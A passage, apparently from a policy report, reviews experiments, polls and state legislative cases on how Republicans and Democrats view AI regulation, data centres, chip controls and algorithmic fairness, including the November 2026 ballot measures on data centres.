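| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

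The statements changed policy views in the expected direction but did not mobilise people. Willingness to sign a petition fell after the optimistic and balanced statements. Fewer people chose the pessimistic petition after the optimistic statement, and fewer chose the optimistic petition after the balanced one. Among people who still wanted to sign something, a larger share chose the balanced petition. The statements also tended to weaken existing beliefs. For example, people who started out optimistic reacted most to pessimistic statements. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference by country or political ideology, although the statements did polarise some groups, including people over 65.

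They conclude that politicians gain little by talking about AI, which would explain why parties had avoided it. I would not rely on that conclusion in 2026, when candidates campaigned on AI regulation in midterm races.

Their one fictitious politician also had no party, and participants were not told that Democrats favoured one statement and Republicans another. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a politician talks about AI, but not what happens when a party claims the issue. The groups' policy views also no longer differed when the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later.

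*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about who wins and loses from AI already split voters along party lines, a split that, in its view, politicians could easily exploit. A survey cannot show that the beliefs came from the parties, but this one does suggest that party labels could build on an existing divide.

For *Ad Machina*, researchers surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's base interest rate. Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, and Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants about one president and some about the other. Support for handing the decision to AI was higher when participants learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell.

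The researchers' estimate of an increase of over 45 per cent is a complier effect, meaning it applies only to people whose belief about Powell's party changed because of the message. The average effect across everyone in the survey would be smaller. The result fits distrust better than spite. People seem to have seen AI as a less partisan decision-maker and to have wanted one most when they thought a rival was in charge. So dislike of the other party can raise support for a use of AI as well as reduce it.

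*Support for AI Development* (2024), a daily tracking survey, found that Republican support for developing AI overtook Democratic support from December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It suggests that partisans may warm to powerful technologies when their own side holds power. *Ad Machina* implies that Democrats under Trump should be keener to let AI replace officials, yet the tracking survey shows them less keen than Republicans on developing AI. Both can be true, because people may want AI to replace a rival's appointees without wanting to give a rival's government a stronger tool. A poll that asks only whether people "support AI" could pick up either attitude.

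Cues can also change how people treat an AI system itself. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. In earlier research on news algorithms, cues from people's own party made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to think the algorithms were biased, but only Democrats also reacted to cues from the other party.

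In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025) told some of 4,451 Americans that Democrats, or Republicans, had used AI to deceive voters. The accused party did not become significantly less popular with its supporters or its opponents. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, reading about deceptive campaigning raised support for strict AI regulation, including a ban on AI development. People blamed the technology more readily than the party, which may make it easier to write rules that both parties can accept.

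### Conversations that break the expected link

Voters usually assume they can guess a person's views from their party. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested what happens when the guess is wrong. In September 2025 they had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each pick a political issue that mattered to them and discuss it with an AI chatbot. They randomly assigned the chatbot to pose as a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with the participant.

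Kim and colleagues used people who had talked to an agreeing member of their own party as the comparison group. Talking to an opponent who agreed with them narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 5.3 points, about 11 per cent of its starting size, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. It also shrank the gap they perceived between the parties' positions on the issue by 19 per cent. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed with them narrowed the gap in warmth by 3.1 points, but mainly because people cooled towards their own party.

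Nobody's own position on the issue shifted much, and participants found the unexpected conversations less satisfying. When 1,627 of them answered a second survey at least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People who had met disagreement in their own party still saw themselves as further from that party on the issue.

The implication for AI policy is modest. When Bannon and Sanders appear at the same conference, each may briefly make the other's party look less alien to the audience. But Kim and colleagues did not ask anyone to accept a bargain, and the effect fades within weeks, too soon to sustain support for a bill through a session of Congress.

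### The missing test

No published experiment appears to have varied which party backs compute monitoring or a fairness audit and then measured support. Several studies come close. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants chose between pairs of regulatory proposals that varied randomly in aim, method and whether they were national or international, but no proposal had a party label. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, a survey of more than 3,200 adults, included a randomised test of side payments, also without party labels, which measured which investments by tech companies the public would prefer in return for accepting data centres. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?*, views of data centres "swing noticeably" when a poll links them to Trump, but data centres are a different issue from rules for tracking chips.

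To study views on fairness, American researchers have randomised how accurate an algorithm is and how unequal its results are. Democrats tended to prefer equal results and Republicans to prefer accuracy, and support for equal results fell sharply as the loss of accuracy grew. This is a real difference in values, and it appeared without a party cue, since the researchers recorded participants' party but did not attach a party to the policy.

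A registered trial by Wang (2026), *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, might have helped, but its registry entry listed no results when last updated in September. The trial was then still in development, with an end date of November 1. Wang planned to have 600 to 800 people reflect on either their economic or their cultural identity, and then divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial varies the kind of identity, not party, and its sample could reliably detect only large differences between the two identity groups, of about half a standard deviation. Two other registered trials on AI policy, by Betai and Chen (2025), in *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, and by Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, vary information and economic literacy.

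An experiment to fill the gap could borrow its wording from existing polls. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* has a question on the Chip Security Act, and the Leadership Conference's *Support for Policies to Prevent AI Discrimination and Bias* (2026) has one on whether companies should have to prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. Both groups campaign on these issues. Both policies had majority support in each party, so a hostile cue would have plenty of room to reduce it.

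Each participant would read both proposals, with a sponsor picked at random from five options: Democrats, Republicans, both parties, nonpartisan experts or nobody. If reactive devaluation is at work, Republicans will like the chip rule less when Democrats sponsor it than when experts do, and Democrats will like it less when Republicans sponsor it. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in support from 60 to 50 per cent, the experiment would need about 385 people from each party per version, or 3,850 in total. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about 15,300.

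A second stage would test for an anti-trade preference with real money. The researchers would offer to give $3 to an AI policy group on the participant's own side if a group on the other side also received an amount that varied between offers. If the participant refused, neither group would get anything. The participant's own side would gain the same $3 in every offer, so a change in refusals could only come from the other side's gain.

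| Other side's group receives | A participant refuses if *w* is above |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 30 |
| $1 | 3 |
| $2 | 1.5 |
| $4 | 0.75 |
| $6 | 0.5 |

Someone who accepts the $4 offer but refuses the $6 one has a *w* between 0.5 and 0.75. Someone who refuses even the 10-cent offer almost certainly objects to helping the other side at all, as Gershon and Fridman's participants did, and a larger or more balanced deal would not win them over.

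Experiments should also test the timing of party cues. In *Preempting polarization*, researchers recruited 851 Republicans for a study of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. They randomly assigned participants to learn the parties' positions either before or after weighing factual arguments. The same design would suit compute monitoring, which is about as unfamiliar to most voters as net neutrality was.

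Lawmakers would be harder to study than voters. If researchers again got answers from only 270 state legislators, as in the gas-tax survey, and split them into two groups shown different sponsors, they could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more, so they could miss an effect like the one in the trade experiment, where the other party's support made a difference of 10 points.

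## What Republican and Democratic voters want from AI policy

Pollsters usually ask about AI rules without naming a party, so the answers give a baseline for measuring how much party cues change opinion. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours safety rules, asked 1,007 likely voters many such questions. According to its *AI Toplines* (2026), 88 per cent of Democrats and 83 per cent of Republicans agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In both parties, 72 per cent supported a bill requiring companies to test those systems for safety before release. Given a choice between light-touch oversight and a formal review of advanced models, like the one for new drugs, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans chose the review.

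The institute recruited its sample from online panels that people volunteer to join, then weighted the answers by age, race, education, gender and 2024 vote. The sample included about 350 people from each party, so a gap of less than about seven points between the parties could be due to chance. The off-switch question was also easy to agree with, because it included no opposing argument or explanation of how the switch would work. Most of the other policy questions included a counterargument.

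*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the survey, calls partisan differences "negligible" and puts the widest gap at 11 points, on export controls, but the survey results include wider gaps. When the only options were a temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation at all, majorities of both parties chose the ban, but the gap was 17 points, with 73 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans in favour.

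The institute asked about checking advanced models before release in several ways, and the parties' answers varied with the wording.

| What the question offered | Democrats in favour (%) | Republicans in favour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts test models for national-security risks, as they already do with major companies | 56 | 65 |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64 | 66 |
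| Required review, against voluntary review | 70 | 62 |
| A bill in Congress requiring safety tests before release | 72 | 72 |
| A review like the one for new drugs, against light-touch oversight | 76 | 64 |

Across the versions, Democratic support varied by 20 points and Republican support by 10. Democrats were least supportive of the two versions that described what the current administration was doing or considering. This fits the experiments on sponsors, since a Democrat who reads "White House officials" in 2026 may think of Trump. But the questions also differed in other ways. The first mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks, for example, and Republicans tend to be more supportive when the subject is national security.

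### Feelings, rules in general and named rules

Pollsters ask people how they feel about AI, whether they want more regulation of it, and whether they support particular rules. The partisan gap varies across these three kinds of question.

Feelings about AI have shifted most clearly along party lines. Since April 2024 Jason Jones, a sociologist at Stony Brook University, has asked 11 Americans every day whether they support further development of AI. In his series, *Support for AI Development*, Republican support overtook Democratic support just after the 2024 election. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support among all respondents fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the series to 0.46 in the 30 days to May 31, 2026. The samples are small and come from a paid survey website, and fewer than 5 per cent of the 8,551 respondents were 65 or older, so the direction of the trend is more reliable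 than the level.

In a Harris Poll that Axios (2026) published in May, 44 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Those figures measure change, so they would include people who still dislike AI but dislike it less than before. The same poll tracks companies' reputations. OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a one-point gap between the parties.

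In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. By October 2026, a gap had opened between the parties. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos polled 2,545 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling. In that poll, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The two polls asked different questions, so some of the change may come from the wording.

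Majorities in both parties want more AI regulation, but the Democratic majority is much larger. In the October poll, 80 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, which has no campaign on AI, asked 1,320 citizens a similar question in June and July. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans said the government had done "too little". In the centre's February and March survey, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the figures were 77 and 53 per cent. The gap between the parties was 22 to 26 points in all three surveys.

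Part of that gap probably reflects who is president, since people judging whether the government is doing enough about AI are also judging Trump's government. In a 2024 Pew survey, when Biden was president, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). It is hard to see what could have reversed the two parties' views except the change of president.

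The gap between the parties narrows when a question does not ask about the government's record. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm for Fox News (2026), 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In *Views of AI and Data Centers*, by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, 63 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

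In April 2025, 66 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans told pollsters at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that the government should regulate AI strictly. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that party had no significant effect after controlling for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Democrats are mostly liberal and Republicans mostly conservative, so controlling for ideology leaves little for party to explain.

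| Question | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | ABC, Post and Ipsos, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | 63 | 47 | 16 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Same poll | 80 | 54 | 26 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80 | 58 | 22 |
| Safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
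| Protect the public before promoting innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83 | 77 | 6 |
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025 | 51 | 50 | 1 |

Questions that name politicians divide people far more. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey. Immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points.

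Republicans also differ according to their attachment to Trump. In the October poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, against 49 per cent of other Republicans. People who join a leader's movement tend to approve of most things he does, so the gap does not prove that loyalty shaped their view of AI. But a poll's "Republican" figure averages two rather different groups.

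Democrats have a small lead over Republicans as the party Americans trust on AI. In October, 26 per cent preferred Democrats and 19 per cent preferred Republicans, while 49 per cent trusted neither. The parties were tied in April. Flaherty, the Democratic strategist, hopes his party will become voters' clear choice on the issue, but neither party is yet.

### Chips and compute

Export controls are popular with voters in both parties, especially Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 72 per cent of Republicans and 61 per cent of Democrats supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. The question included the objection that controls could hurt American companies.

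Republican and Democratic voters seem to want different things from such a policy. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in late June for *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. In the May Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

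That contrast arises partly because respondents had only two options. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological rivalry, Gallup added the option of working with a small group of allies, and only 19 per cent of Republicans preferred to work alone. Still, 58 per cent of Democrats wanted a larger group of allies, compared with 30 per cent of Republicans. A rule that tracks chips to keep them from China would suit most Republicans, while Democrats might want the same tracking as part of an international agreement. That difference could leave room for a bargain over how to use the data, though no pollster seems to have asked voters about this.

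Pollsters have paid much less attention to domestic compute governance. The institute's earlier poll on tracking chips concerned smuggling abroad, and there appears to be no poll by party on whether American companies should report large training runs to the US government, or whether cloud providers should check who rents their chips.

### Bias and fairness

The evidence is thinnest on bias. The AI Policy Institute's June survey had no question on biased decisions or fairness audits. The Leadership Conference's poll found support in both parties for a rule against discrimination, but the Leadership Conference is a campaign group.

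In neutral polls, Democrats are more concerned than Republicans that AI will increase inequality. In an October poll by ABC and its partners, 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans said AI carried a high risk of increasing economic inequality. That 30-point gap is larger than the one on regulation in the same poll. In Pew's June survey, 60 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans expected AI to widen inequality between countries.

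Economic inequality is a different subject from disparate impact, and someone can worry about one without worrying about the other. But if the word "inequality" alone produces a 30-point gap between the parties, a question about unequal results between racial groups could well produce a larger one. The experiments on accuracy and equal results also suggest this.

Republicans and Democrats may be more alike in disliking decisions made by machines. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes a survey in which Americans were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them than with using it themselves. It doesn't break down that result by party. A neutral pollster could fill this gap cheaply by asking one sample about an audit for "errors" and another about an audit for "unequal results between groups".

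### Agents and control

Voters of both parties want humans to stay in control of AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 87 per cent of Democrats and 82 per cent of Republicans said Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 84 and 83 per cent, respectively, said companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them.

Republicans hold this view despite being less frightened than Democrats. In the October poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The two results are compatible, since people may want precautions against a danger they think is unlikely. Majorities of both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, which is a more familiar danger and, with AI agents, a more immediate one.

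The survey question closest to liability for AI agents comes from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes preemption. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans, with large samples in five Republican states and Michigan. Nationally, 69 per cent favoured major financial penalties for a company whose AI system "went rogue" and shut down a power plant. Only 43 per cent favoured them when a system gave a student wrong study help, so respondents were not favouring penalties for every AI error. Voters in the Republican states were usually at least as supportive as the national sample.

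No poll appears to give separate results for Republicans and Democrats on which actions an AI agent should need human permission for, or on how to divide the blame between the developer and the user. Hawley's plan tries to settle the second question.

Few voters in either party share the White House's wish to bar states from regulating AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans supported a bar, while about half of each party would let states regulate until Congress passes a law. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), only 15 per cent of each party wanted states to take the lead, compared with 57 per cent of Democrats and 48 per cent of Republicans who preferred the federal government. A deal that replaced state laws with substantive federal rules would fit both surveys better than preemption alone.

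### Beliefs about winners and losers

The main sign that this agreement may not last is a survey of Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's winners and losers followed party lines. Sophie Borwein and four co-authors asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). They then used a statistical method to group respondents by their pattern of answers and found four types of belief.

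People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to slow or stop job losses, including bans on some automated systems. People who were optimistic about AI preferred retraining and help for workers who change industries. Both groups can support "regulation" in a poll but disagree about specific bills.

By contrast, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people's left-right position did not predict whether they wanted AI regulated, whether they preferred safety to innovation, or whether they preferred governments to companies as regulators. How risky they thought AI was did predict their support for regulation. For the paper, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025.

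Borwein's team asked who would gain and lose economically, which left and right have long argued about, while Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether to regulate and with what aim. Ideology also differs from party identity, and only 2,012 of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were American, so their combined figures could hide a party effect in the United States. Americans as a whole showed no clear preference between national and international regulation, which is what we would expect if Democrats and Republicans leaned in opposite directions, as they did in the Fox News poll.

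### Is the agreement shallow?

Voters may agree about AI policy because they have hardly thought about it. Many lack basic information. A third of Americans told Pew they weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead in AI, and a third told Annenberg they didn't know whether Washington or the states should lead on regulation. The AI Policy Institute's respondents were also less certain about more specific questions. While 9 per cent were unsure about an off switch, 20 per cent were unsure about giving the federal office that tests AI models a permanent legal basis.

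Lundgren and Tallberg found that more knowledgeable people were more supportive of regulation, which is evidence against ignorance as the reason for the agreement. People who use AI more do worry less about it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29 per cent of heavy users expected AI to harm the country, against 54 per cent of people who had not used it in the past month. But the two groups were almost equally opposed to a nearby data centre, at 60 per cent of heavy users and 64 per cent of non-users.

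A more serious weakness is that voters give AI low priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27 per cent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A lawmaker who ignores opinions like these will lose few votes, even when a large majority holds them.

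The wording of a question can also create or remove a divide. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent chose Democrats and 46 per cent chose Republicans. When ABC's poll let people choose neither party, about half did.

Opinions have also changed unusually fast. In an August 2026 poll for the climate outlet Heatmap, 75 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to Common Dreams' *'I've Never Seen This'*. A year earlier they were evenly divided, with 43 per cent in favour and 42 per cent opposed. In the new poll, opponents outnumbered supporters by 75 points among Democrats and by 43 among Republicans. Both parties had moved in the same direction, against the president's advice. Views that change this fast could reverse, or the parties could diverge. Daron Shaw, a Fox News pollster, said in the network's *Move over Big Brother,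 voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) that attitudes on AI regulation "remain fluid".

Many polls leave out the drawbacks of a rule. In April, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the usual objection, that stricter regulation might mean losing the lead to China. A majority still preferred stricter regulation, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans care much more about that lead than Democrats do, so the result by party matters more than the total.

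Republican and Democratic voters did differ when the AI Policy Institute asked about data centres. When the alternative to a local ban was a data centre with no AI rules, 63 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans chose the ban. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety, security and job-protection rules, support for the ban fell by about 20 points in each party. Republicans then preferred the regulated data centre by 54 per cent to 29, while Democrats split evenly, 44 to 44. Many voters in both parties therefore object to unregulated data centres, but many more Democrats than Republicans object to regulated ones too. A deal that allowed construction in return for safety rules would therefore appeal more to Republican voters than to Democratic ones, which is the reverse of the positions their leaders have taken.

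### What voters did in November 2026

An election is a better test of what voters want than a poll because people have to turn up, and because one side may be spending money to change their minds. On November 3, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted as many as 47 measures.

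Most of these measures were milder than headlines about a "ban" suggested. A common type, especially in the Midwest, limited only projects that draw more than 25 megawatts of power, and some lasted only 180 days. A few were much stricter, such as a Kansas measure that imposed a 10-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects.

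Slade, Stockton and colleagues counted 265,967 votes across the measures in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, 77 per cent of them for restrictions. Their outlet, More Perfect Union, campaigns against the industry, but Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) gives the same percentage. One opposition group estimated that companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

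It is harder to establish whether Republican and Democratic places voted alike, because nobody appears to have published the results by each locality's party balance. The available results look similar. In Joliet, Illinois, a Democratic-leaning city, nearly 80 per cent voted for restrictions. In Urbana, Ohio, the seat of a county that Trump has won by very wide margins, 76 per cent voted for an outright ban, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. If Republicans cast 60 per cent of Urbana's votes, at least 60 per cent of them must have supported the ban, even if every other voter supported it.

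Statewide evidence from Ohio, where voters approved about half of all the measures, fits with that. An October poll by Ohio Northern University found that 55 per cent of respondents across the state opposed data centres in their communities. In FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), the director of the university's public policy institute said that opinion hardly varied between cities, suburbs and farming areas. Rural Ohio votes heavily Republican, so if the parties were strongly divided, opinion should have varied more between these areas.

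These places are not a sample of the country. The measures drew about 6,000 votes on average, and more than half reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, which happens where opposition is already organised. National polls avoid that problem and still find majorities in both parties against a local data centre. In October, 81 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans were opposed. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an original August survey of 1,000 adults, in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans were opposed.

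The election also suggests that some people vote on AI. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The figure in Jain's poll was only 6 per cent, but Jain asked people to pick two issues from everything that concerned them, while exit poll respondents could call any number of issues major. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and many voters may have cared more about electricity bills than about AI itself.

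Opposition to data centres did little to loosen party loyalty. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a data centre in their area, and that most of those opponents voted for Republican candidates anyway. The issue may still have moved some voters. The August survey linked opposition to data centres with an intention to vote Democratic, even after controlling for party and ideology. Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which Democratic support among people within about a mile of a data centre rose from 54 to 61 per cent between May and October, compared with a rise from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. Neither finding proves that data centres changed votes, since people who were already turning against Trump may also have turned against the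 data centres he supports.

A Republican voter in Urbana could vote for both a ban and a Republican congressional candidate on the same ballot. Her representative in Washington has to choose between policy and party, because a federal AI bill comes with sponsors, a position from party leaders and a president who may oppose it.

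## What state and local officials think, and how they have voted

State legislators have faced that choice more often than members of Congress, because the states have passed hundreds of AI laws and Congress very few. Their votes are public, and researchers have surveyed legislators and tracked which party sponsors AI bills.

### Legislators before ChatGPT

In December 2021, eleven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators for *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Offices in 44 states replied, 129 in all. Of these, 96 per cent wanted AI to be managed carefully. On timing, 65 per cent thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties.

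| View | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Would support a data-privacy law | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: product and news recommendations | 53 | 48 | 5 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28 | 31 | −3 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating work | 30 | 18 | 12 |
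| Risks outweigh benefits: police use | 51 | 18 | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65 | 29 | 36 |

The parties were about equally worried but disagreed about how far government should go. Among Republicans, 53 per cent wanted officials to monitor AI without formally regulating it, and 8 per cent wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely to support more government expertise in AI. Yet 45 per cent of all respondents would back a law requiring companies to assess the risks of some AI products, and support did not differ significantly by party.

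The legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did, the largest party difference in the rankings. Democrats gave more weight to international bodies and, in general, to academics, though the parties valued academics equally on the ethics of AI and on security and competitiveness.

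All these figures are shaky because the response rate was under 2 per cent. Legislators who answer an email about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and the survey allowed staff to reply for them. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample but 54 per cent of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap between percentages near 50 had to reach roughly 18 points to be distinguishable from chance. The small gaps in the table therefore rule out a large party divide among the people who replied, but not a moderate one.

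The wording of the policing question may have widened the gap between the parties. It mentioned civil rights groups' complaint that predictive software leads to more arrests in minority neighbourhoods, an argument the parties already disagreed about.

The survey is also dated. Its examples of AI were things like facial recognition and factory robots, and it had no questions on frontier models or AI agents. A more recent anonymous poll, in March 2026, drew replies from 40 members of Ohio's legislature, nearly a third of the total. Most of them used AI in their work as legislators, but according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), confusion persisted over how to regulate it and who should do so.

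### Four triggers and "subsystem shopping"

Jacobson and colleagues also studied four episodes of lawmaking in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022, using votes, testimony and floor speeches. They argue that four things can turn a new issue partisan.

The problem definition is the harm that a sponsor says the bill will address. The policy tool is what the bill requires people to do, such as telling job applicants about the software or sending data to a regulator. The stakeholders are the groups that testify and lobby. The policy area, which political scientists call a subsystem, is the established field the bill falls under, such as insurance or policing, with its own committees, lobbies and long-running disputes.

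| Trigger | What went with agreement | What went with a party split |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Secrecy about how a tool works (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination in insurance (Colorado, 2021) |
| Policy tool | Notice and consent for job applicants (Illinois, 2019) | Reporting applicants' race to the state (Illinois, 2021) |
| Stakeholders | Academics as the largest group of witnesses (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights groups (Colorado, 2021) |
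| Policy area | Schools combined with policing (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance regulation (Colorado, 2021) |

Subsystem shopping means choosing a less contested policy area for a bill. AI bills are well suited to this because people use AI in almost every field. A sponsor who wants limits on facial recognition can present them as a policing bill, which invites the usual arguments about crime, or as a bill about schools or government technology, which may avoid them. The older term "venue shopping" means choosing a friendlier institution, such as a court instead of a legislature, whereas subsystem shopping can take place within a single legislature.

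### How an Idaho bill won every vote

Some courts use software to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican in the Idaho House, sponsored a bill that would have required proof that such tools were free of bias.

At the committee hearing, supporters warned that the software could let racial bias into bail decisions. Representative Hartgen replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence attorneys also opposed the bill. He said cash bail already discriminated against poor defendants, and that, because of "a theoretical potential problem", the bill would delay a reform that could help them.

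Chaney and his main ally, Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, then stopped pressing the point about race and stressed instead that companies could hide their formulas as trade secrets, so nobody could tell how much weight each factor carried. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The example interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject from criminal justice to government use of software in general.

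The committee narrowly approved the bill. Chaney then agreed to drop the requirement on bias but keep the one that opened the tools' documents to the public, with no exception for trade secrets. The amended bill passed unanimously.

The objection was to a particular clause, and removing it won votes, as we would expect from a real disagreement about policy. Because Republicans dominated the legislature, much of the persuading must have happened within one party. The case is therefore better evidence about how to word a bill than about hostility between Republicans and Democrats.

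Lobbying helped to produce the agreement. The American Bail Coalition represents companies that insure bail, which lose business when courts release more people without it, so they had a commercial reason to obstruct the use of the software. Although the vote was unanimous, not everyone necessarily gained. If the defence lawyers were right, some poor defendants stayed in jail longer.

Colorado offers a closer test of party feeling because Democrats controlled its legislature when it passed two AI bills, in 2021 and 2022. The 2021 bill, on discrimination in insurers' use of algorithms, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among those who opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. The 2022 bill paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools.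 It was stricter, but Republicans split over it, and some who had loudly opposed the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics supported the facial recognition bill, and only the company Clearview AI and a security trade group testified against it.

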